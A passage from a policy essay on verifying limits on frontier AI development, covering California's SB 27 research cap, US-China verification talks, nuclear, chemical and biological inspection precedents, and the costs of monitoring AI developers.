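Their main objection is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They think a new model below that size can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a delay of several months, so companies could do their research with small models. This seems to require faster progress than most estimates show. For a new 10^25 FLOP model to match a 10^26 FLOP model from six months earlier, training efficiency would have to rise tenfold in six months, a rate of a hundredfold a year. Learning from a larger model could close some of the gap. Epoch AI cites the early case of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of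 the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. The exemption may therefore do little harm in 2027, but it will matter more every year, and the legislature should at least let the regulator lower the threshold.

The bill also measures computing in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. Suppose a company uses 50,000 older chips for research and serves customers with 50,000 newer chips that each perform four times as many operations. Half its chips are used for research, but only 20% of its operations count as research. The state could prevent this by publishing a conversion table in H100-equivalents and requiring every company to use it.

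Companies might avoid the limits by letting startups use their models to do the research and then adopting the results. That would be hard to prevent without restricting ordinary customers, many of whom do AI research of some kind.

Verification is the most serious weakness. Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Even large fines would do little during that period, because nobody would be in a position to discover a breach. The fines could reach the greater of $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue for each violation each day. At 0.1%, a company with revenue of $50 billion would risk $50 million a day for each violation.

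Congress might also override the whole scheme through the Great American AI Act, which Newsweek describes as still a discussion draft.

### Checking a limit on research

Research is harder to monitor than training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, far too little for a satellite survey to find. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

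But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory might still discover a new method, but it could not scale it up in a monitored data centre without risking detection.

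Scher lists 28 mechanisms, including whistleblower channels and sting operations, for an international agreement that would ban some kinds of AI research. A law like SB 27 would need fewer of them, because it limits how known companies use their computers. The most relevant ones are for examining code, data and how models are used.

| What inspectors examine | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An AI reviewer reads code, experiment logs and documents, and reports only suspected breaches | Inspectors must be sure that it saw everything and that nobody fooled it |
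| Training data | Inspectors confirm which data went into a model, then look for prohibited kinds | The methods need more research, and a forbidden improvement is hard to define |
| Use of models | Classifiers read prompts and answers for signs of forbidden research | Users can disguise the work or run a model on unmonitored chips |

Scher gives no probabilities for any of these and is unsure how easy verification would be. Tests of finished models could add evidence, since an unexplained jump in ability suggests that someone has been improving the methods. But nobody can predict a model's ability very precisely from its computing power and data, so a jump would justify little more than an investigation.

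To check compliance with SB 27's cap, an auditor would need to know who started each job and why. Power meters and network traffic may show that a chip is running a model, but a customer's coding session and a company's own research agent can look much the same in that data. The auditor would also need records by account and project, plus a sample of the work itself.

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much they intrude on privacy. Protecting whistleblowers intrudes on almost nobody. Asking several employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way also intrudes little, though Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator. Software that monitors researchers' work devices is much more intrusive, and classifiers that scan every prompt would also scan customers' private conversations. Automated systems could limit the harm by passing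 only suspicious material to a person, but inspectors could still read the flagged conversations.

Legitimate science could suffer as well. Scher discusses requiring researchers at high-risk organisations to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so a cautious reviewer might block harmless work, and nobody would discover the mistake because the rejected ideas would never be tested. Safety researchers would probably face review often, because they use many of the same methods as people who make models more capable. Scher warns that governments could also misuse such powers for political repression. A limit on computing at a few very large companies is much easier to defend than a system for approving ideas, and legislators should keep the two separate.

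### The case for acting early

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the option of setting limits if they wait for better verification tools. The spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, and the discovery of more efficient methods would be almost impossible to undo because people would still know the algorithms. A dangerous model would also be hard to get rid of, because it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no one knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy.

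Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and argues that governments should therefore act early. This reasoning is a little too convenient, since it would have justified acting early in any year and doesn't indicate when to stop. But it is a good argument for the modest steps Barnett proposes, such as tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and requiring companies to report their models' abilities. These steps cost little and would still be useful if the danger turned out smaller than expected.

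Capping research needs stronger evidence because a cap holds back useful work along with dangerous work. But California could start the independent checks on how companies use their computing sooner, before it settles the size of the cap. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, checks that begin in October 2028 will be too late to show whether companies obeyed the cap when it mattered most.

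## Verification between rival states

If California suspects a developer of hiding something, it can subpoena the company's records and sue. Neither the United States nor China has such power over laboratories in the other country. No court has authority over both governments, so a government that catches the other cheating can only protest, retaliate or leave the agreement. Inspectors therefore need to detect violations early, because if a secret training run takes three months and they discover it in the fourth, the other side already has the model.

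Some of the safeguards that work on companies are also weaker against states. An employee who reports a hidden project to California's attorney general has some legal protection, but one who reports it to a foreign government may go to prison for espionage. Each side would suspect the other of spying through its inspection equipment. Some of the computers would do military or intelligence work, or stand next to equipment that does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness needed to prove a state's compliance may also make that state less safe.

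Better tools may not remove the tradeoff between catching violations and protecting each state's research. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose inspectors use AI to analyse a data centre's records. They catch more violations, but they also learn more about the rival's research. The rival then gives them less detail, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the inspectors' country use that doubt to demand more inspections.

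### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

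The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered a good deal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and five of them were tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 28% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. But each extra visit carried a military risk rather than a commercial one, because inspectors could also use it to spy.

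The comparison with AI fails in two ways. An underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country's borders, so inspectors can use instruments abroad to work out where to look. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a training run gives off no signal from which a distant observer could work out what the computers are doing. Daley also points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to accept limits.

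Later experience with nuclear tests was more encouraging. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. A 1974 treaty between the two countries limiting the size of underground tests came into force two years later. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites Cold War work on verification as a precedent. An AI version could be quite small, with each country staging a breach on a test cluster and letting the other try to detect it.

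### Iraq's hidden programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Before 1991 it concentrated on the material states had declared. Plant operators kept accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measured samples, fitted seals and installed cameras. This required some paperwork and staff time from the operators, but it seldom interfered much with their business.

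Iraq passed nuclear inspections while secretly trying to build a bomb. Inspectors visited the reactors Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The full programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors broader powers. States that accept it must declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. The protocol applied to manufacturers and laboratories that had never dealt with inspectors before.

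Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's tools could help AI inspectors. Some lessons carry over easily. An AI agreement should let inspectors enter every building on a declared site, because Iraq hid its work a short walk from the reactors they were checking. The wipe test, however, has no good equivalent. Uranium particles can cling to a wall for years, so an IAEA inspector can collect evidence with a cotton cloth after a violation. A computation leaves nothing behind once someone has erased the disks, so AI inspectors would need tamper-proof logs in place beforehand.

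### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can also help to make weapons. Its inspectors check a plant's declarations and look for signs of banned production. A routine inspection takes about a day at a low-risk plant and can take several days at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

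Companies accepted this partly because of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors don't learn a product's recipe. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random.

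An AI data centre could not log off its computers during an inspection, since they are what the inspectors have come to check. Even standing next to a computer, an inspector can learn almost nothing about its work without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Random access is also less useful than at a chemical plant. If inspectors may enter four of a site's ten halls, they have a 40% chance of choosing the one that hides a violation, and a 78% chance of choosing it at least once in three visits. Those odds assume that the violation stays in one hall, as a chemical reactor would, but a developer could move a computing job within minutes of learning which halls the inspectors had picked. Both sides would therefore have to record what every hall was doing before the inspectors made their choice.

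The yes-or-no chemical test is the most useful part of the precedent. It resembles the sealed facility that re-runs a developer's work and reports only whether the result matches. But chemists have a list of substances to test for, and nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous computations.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but included no means of verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspicious ones.

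The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. American drug companies had lobbied hard against intrusive visits. Fear that the protocol would harm industry helped to defeat it, and it never came into force. That fear had some basis, because a sample from a fermenter might reveal a valuable production strain. A clean result would also prove little, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine one month and a pathogen the next.

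AI developers could make the same complaint about their model weights. But a sealed facility can check their data without revealing it, and nothing similar exists for a flask of bacteria. Frontier training is also harder to hide because it needs thousands of chips, while a dangerous biological project may fit into an ordinary laboratory. That advantage shrinks as AI methods become more efficient, so verifying AI may come to resemble verifying biology if governments wait long enough.

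### Turning goals into claims

Chinese and Western scholars have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check.

Suppose the two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without telling the other. No inspector can check this directly, but it breaks down into claims such as these:

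- this list includes every site in the country with more than 1,000 AI chips;
- these records cover all the work those chips did in March;
- no job in the records exceeded the limit.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In the example, oversight would include interviewing staff and reviewing documents. A cryptographic proof could show that a job stayed below the limit, and power meters or network taps could test whether the records were complete. A government that distrusted one kind of evidence could compare it with the others. They are cautious about how soon any of this could work, noting that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that both countries would have to find arrangements they could accept.

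Harack and colleagues estimate which verification methods could be ready, and when. They are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. The table gives their July 2025 estimates.

| Agreement | Verifiable if it began at once? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
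|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

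The quickest technical route would use devices separate from the chips, for instance on network cables, which might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. Adding new security features to the chips would take years and might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Simpler devices don't need the most advanced factories, so the two countries could make them together, which would reduce the fear of hidden flaws.

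The plan also needs a sealed facility that both sides would build and guard. Armies are unlikely to want foreigners near their computers. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and monitor before the army moved them to an undisclosed place. They also recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment. This is easy while a data centre is still being planned, and it would make later inspections much less alarming.

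*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise finds that most technical methods need years of research, but it argues that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A government that wants verification soon therefore has to accept more intrusion, and the main benefit of research done now would be more privacy later.

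### Switching the chips off

The simplest thing to verify about a chip is that it is off, so governments could fall back on a complete shutdown. Inspectors would check the chips against a registry, cut the power, seal the racks and return unannounced to check that the seals were intact and no chips were missing. They would not need to see any code, data or weights, so a shutdown would reveal very little to a rival. The inspections would also give some warning of a breach. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors visit every week, they should discover the restart with most of the run still to go.

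Idling 100,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour would cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent, and hospitals and businesses would lose the models they had been using. Better verification would let much of that work continue. If inspectors could confirm that 70,000 of the chips were serving customers, only the other 30,000 would have to stop.

One way to permit inference but not training is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 3 bytes, the group needs to send out

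128 × 2,000 × 3 ≈ 770,000 bytes a second.

Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full update is 2 trillion bytes, which would take about 30 days to send at that speed. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange updates many thousands of times.

Developers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, so the real margin is much smaller than this suggests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers cheap measures such as unplugging the cables between racks. It concludes that, to be confident these measures worked, verifiers would have to account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or reproduce the outputs so precisely that almost no capacity remained for hidden messages. The essay reports no known prototype that met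 any of these standards. In an emergency, governments might therefore have to choose between turning everything off and trusting an untested system.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China presented a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, but Washington made no matching announcement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders signed nothing on AI.

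In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of those talks. Days later the two countries' leaders agreed to set up the warning channel and hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are nearly identical except that the US version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". In both passages the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither passage mentions verification.

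Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

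Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

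Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not include this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

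As of early December 2026, none of these published commitments provides for verification. The warning channel depends on a government's willingness to report its own failures. The military understanding is harder to verify, because it concerns the kind of AI that Harack and colleagues consider least verifiable. An observer might confirm that an officer approved a strike, but not that the officer had enough time or information to refuse.

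### Whether verification must come first

Some argue that a serious agreement is impossible until each side can check the other. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* takes this position and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving today's safe uses. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, also supports verification, calling for replicable tests by third parties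 and records that nobody can secretly alter.

Other proposals start with more limited cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It contrasts the views of two people. Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own, while the analyst Paul Triolo envisions a mechanism for managing crises. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

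AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the assumption that verification needs advanced technology. It proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware. That might well work, but this kind of access is what governments are most reluctant to give. It seems unlikely that either country would let the other's officials into its best laboratory unless both were already very frightened.

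How much verification a state needs depends on what it stands to lose. Write B for its benefit if both sides keep an agreement, D for its loss if the other side cheats undetected, and q for the chance of that happening. Joining makes sense if (1 − q)B > qD, or

q < B / (B + D).

With a halt to frontier training, undetected cheating might do nine times as much harm as the agreement does good. The agreement would then be worth joining only if the chance of undetected cheating, q, were below 10%. With an exchange of testing methods, the harm might be only a tenth of the benefit, so the agreement would be worth joining even if q were as high as 90%.

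Modest agreements can come first, provided they don't rely on unverified promises not to build something dangerous. Such a promise can be worse than none, because an honest state may give up its own programme while its rival continues in secret, as happened with biological weapons. The dialogue could also prepare for stricter agreements. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to develop verification measures, and cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

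Daley describes a possible next step, in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat check the records. Neither would have to stop anything, so each would lose less if the other cheated than it would under a cap. But a country that expected even a short lead to become permanent would still have good reason to hide its best run.

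## What monitoring costs AI development

The most visible cost of monitoring is the auditor's fee, because the developer gets an invoice for it. The developer also pays its own staff to prepare evidence and uses some of its computing power for checks. It may have to hold back a finished model or show outsiders information it would rather keep secret. Monitoring also keeps some projects from being started, a loss that doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

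### Fees, staff and computing

Companies have published little about what they pay for frontier AI audits, so the fee of $10 million a year used here is an assumption. A company enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on development over three years, an average of $3.33 billion a year. The fee would be about 0.3% of that annual spending. The smallest company in the tier below spends a tenth as much, so the same fee would be about 3% of its spending. That company needs only a simpler compliance audit, which should cost less, but probably more than a tenth as much.

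Better figures exist for other industries, though some come from people with a reason to make them large. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects several, including an academic estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. If our developer spends a fifth of its $3.33 billion on wages, 1.34% of that would be about $9 million a year, close to the assumed audit fee.

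At the other extreme, the bank HSBC estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its US business. HSBC had admitted serious failures in its money-laundering controls in 2012, so it had good reason to spend heavily and to publicize the spending. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put the yearly cost of such compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion.

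The costs of AI rules are disputed too. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had misapplied their figures and greatly overstated the total. They also had an interest, since they were defending their own work.

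Estimates of what monitoring rules cost tend to be too high because they include some work that companies would do anyway. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities should count only the extra testing, paperwork and delay that a law adds.

The computing needed for technical checks could cost more than the auditors. Cankaya aims to keep this overhead below 10%, and ideally below 1%. If our developer spends half its budget on computing, a 1% overhead would cost $17 million a year and a 10% overhead would cost $167 million. Cankaya wants the technology to work, so the goal may be optimistic and the true cost higher.

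Special equipment can also be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control rules add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in American nuclear plants. Requiring specially certified chips might raise chip prices in a similar way. Network taps look less expensive, because they would work with chips that developers already own.

The government also has to pay for its part of the work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, notes that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops tests for advanced models. That is about 0.5% of the $20 billion a year that six developers who only just qualified for the top tier would spend together.

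### The price of waiting

Some rules cost little to follow but take a long time. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report on the environmental reviews that American law requires before major federal projects. A review cost between $250,000 and $2 million, a small sum for a large project, but took 1,675 days on average. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

One way to price a delay is by how quickly models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, at METR, find that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a developer holds a finished model for m months, the model is behind the newest ones on release by

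1 − 2^(−m / 3.6).

A model held back for one month can complete tasks up to a length about 17.5% shorter than the newest models can. If the newest models can complete a 20-hour task, the delayed model can complete one of about 16.5 hours.

The table adds the revenue the company would lose. It assumes a company with annual revenue of $1.67 billion, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a new model that would raise that revenue by 20%.

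| Length of hold | How far behind on METR's measure | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4% | $6 million |
| One month | 17.5% | $27 million |
| Three months | 44% | $83 million |
| Six months | 69% | $166 million |

On these assumptions, a one-month hold costs nearly three times as much as a year of audits. A company that releases four models a year and waits a month for each would lose over $100 million.

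The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. With a 10% change, a month's hold would leave a model between 16% and 19% behind in task length. That percentage is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Being 17.5% behind in task length therefore doesn't make a model 17.5% less capable, and it certainly doesn't make it 17.5% less useful.

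The figure may also overstate what customers lose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If real usefulness grows more slowly than test results, customers lose less by waiting a month.

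A waiting period could set developers back more if progress speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a one-month hold would leave a model 32% behind. A waiting period set by law in 2026 could then be about twice as burdensome a year or two later.

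Several things limit the damage from a hold on release. The company can still train its next model and can usually use the finished one internally, though California's SB 27 would delay one internal use, automated research. If every rival must wait too, none of them falls behind the others, although all their customers wait. The hold lasts only as long as the work left to do when training ends. An embedded evaluator who has followed a model for months might need another week, while an outsider seeing it for the first time might need six. The FRONTIER Act does not make developers wait for approval before a release, so it would cause delays mainly through emergency orders.

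### The cost of exposed secrets

Exposure of secrets is the harm from monitoring that companies mention most readily, and it is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because it feared helping rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the company under review is also best placed to exaggerate the risk.

Suppose a monitor's mistake causes an ordinary leak that lets rivals catch up by a month, costing the company the same $27 million as a one-month hold. If this has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected cost is roughly $1.4 million a year, well below the audit fee. The theft of a model's weights would be far worse. If the model had cost $1 billion to develop and a thief could sell or copy it, even a 1% yearly chance of theft would add as much as $10 million a year to the expected cost.

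Serious leaks matter much more than frequent small ones, and a regulator can make the serious ones less likely while still seeing almost as much. An auditor can read training records on the company's premises without moving the model's weights. Hashes and sealed facilities also reduce the risk during technical checks.

### Work that nobody begins

The best evidence on abandoned projects comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, recording every three months which were available and roughly how many people used them. When the law took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%.

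Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm. The drop in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed and abandoned future successes along with failures. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

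The study has no real control group, because the law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based. Janßen and colleagues looked at Apple's store to rule out a change specific to Google, and found that the number of new apps there also fell by about half. The Apple data covered only new apps, so it is less useful for explaining why so many existing apps left. A survey of 650 German developers supports the link with the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who had stayed in business, so the true shares may be higher.

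Very little of this applies directly to a frontier developer. Someone who earns €2,000 a year from an app will withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer €3,000, but a company that spends $3.33 billion a year will not give up over a $10 million audit. The study also measured the harm to users and developers but not the value of the privacy people gained.

The point about unpredictable success does apply to AI, because researchers can't reliably tell in advance which experiments will work. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 small experiments a year, and having to fill out a form for each one leads its staff to drop the 200 that look least promising. If they are poor judges of promise, they lose close to a fifth of their discoveries. Monitoring rules should therefore apply to the company and its large training runs, and exempt small experiments as far as possible.

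### When firms avoid growing

Rules that apply only once a company reaches a certain size can discourage it from growing that large. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used patents to study how this threshold affected innovation.

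They found that the share of firms with new patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Since small firms might differ in other ways, they then looked at how firms responded when demand suddenly grew in their export markets. Firms usually patented more, but those just under the threshold increased their patenting much less, presumably because success would have pushed them over it.

Aghion and colleagues estimate from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimated loss of innovation is 15.2% among manufacturers that export. These estimates depend on their economic model, but the drop below the threshold is visible in the data without it.

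The harm was almost entirely confined to minor inventions. Patents in the top 10% by later citations showed almost no drop near the 50-employee threshold. A firm that accepts the extra rules wants to grow well past 50 employees, so it has less reason to pursue a minor invention that would take it only to 51.

The closest parallel in AI is a company approaching one of the FRONTIER Act's tiers. A company may forgo a few dozen extra employees to avoid a works council, but few would turn down billions in revenue to avoid an outside assessment. The spending test also covers 36 months and includes affiliated companies, so deliberately staying just below it would be awkward.

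The compute threshold is much easier to avoid. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP gets a model almost as good as one trained with 10^26 and takes on no new duties. Stopping there would harm innovation very little but would weaken monitoring considerably. Newcomers have the most reason to do it, because a company that has already crossed the threshold with an earlier model would still have its general duties.

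### Rules that changed the direction of innovation

Other studies find that rules redirected research. The EU's carbon market makes large industrial sites pay for their emissions. It covers sites based on criteria such as size, so a regulated company can be similar to an unregulated one. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezlepretre, 2016) compared such companies and found that the market had increased regulated firms' low-carbon innovation by as much as 10%, without reducing their patenting in other fields.

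GDPR may have had a mixed effect on innovation in larger businesses. According to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, 40% of German firms said the law had affected their innovation. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022) used a German survey that follows the same firms over time, and found that GDPR stimulated additional innovation but moved it away from radical ideas. A later version, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023), suggests that firms had to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for developing entirely new ones. Its comparison relies partly on firms' own reports of whether the law had helped or hindered them.

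This is the opposite of the French result, where regulation reduced minor inventions but not radical ones. The difference is probably that the French rules penalised firms for growing past a size threshold, while GDPR took up staff time in firms of every size. A leading AI developer is far above any such threshold, so the effect of monitoring would be closer to that of GDPR. The people best able to answer an assessor's questions are often senior researchers, and it is hard to make up for their lost time by spending more money.

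The carbon market is a more hopeful comparison but a looser one, because it pays companies for every tonne of carbon they avoid, whereas a duty to accept monitoring doesn't pay developers for being safer. The duty does give them a reason to look for cheaper ways to prove that they have kept the rules, and that could bring money to the still-small field that develops them.

### Competition and relocation

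Critics of AI regulation say it protects the companies already in the lead. The German results from Rammer and colleagues give this some support, since larger and older firms saw bigger increases in revenue from improved products than smaller and younger ones. The difference between 0.3% and 3% of spending shows how this could happen in AI. A big company that publicly welcomes audits may be sincere, but it also knows that smaller rivals would find them harder to afford.

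Supporters reply that the rules cover only a few companies. King points out that the vast majority of AI companies would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. This seems a good answer for startups that build on other companies' models. It is weaker for a company that hopes to join the leaders, because that company would reach the $1 billion spending threshold well before it caught up with them.

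Another fear is that strict rules would drive AI research abroad, and particularly that the United States would lose its lead to China. O'Keefe and Frazier take the concern seriously but note that China has also intervened in its own AI companies. A company would gain very little by moving just to avoid an audit, because a large data centre costs billions of dollars and laws like GDPR and the EU AI Act apply to companies that sell in Europe wherever they are based. Long delays and caps on research give companies a stronger reason to move. A company that expected a six-month hold to leave its models 69% behind its foreign rivals' might well consider leaving, or at least doing its most advanced work elsewhere. The risk of relocation is therefore a good argument against long compulsory waits but not against audits.

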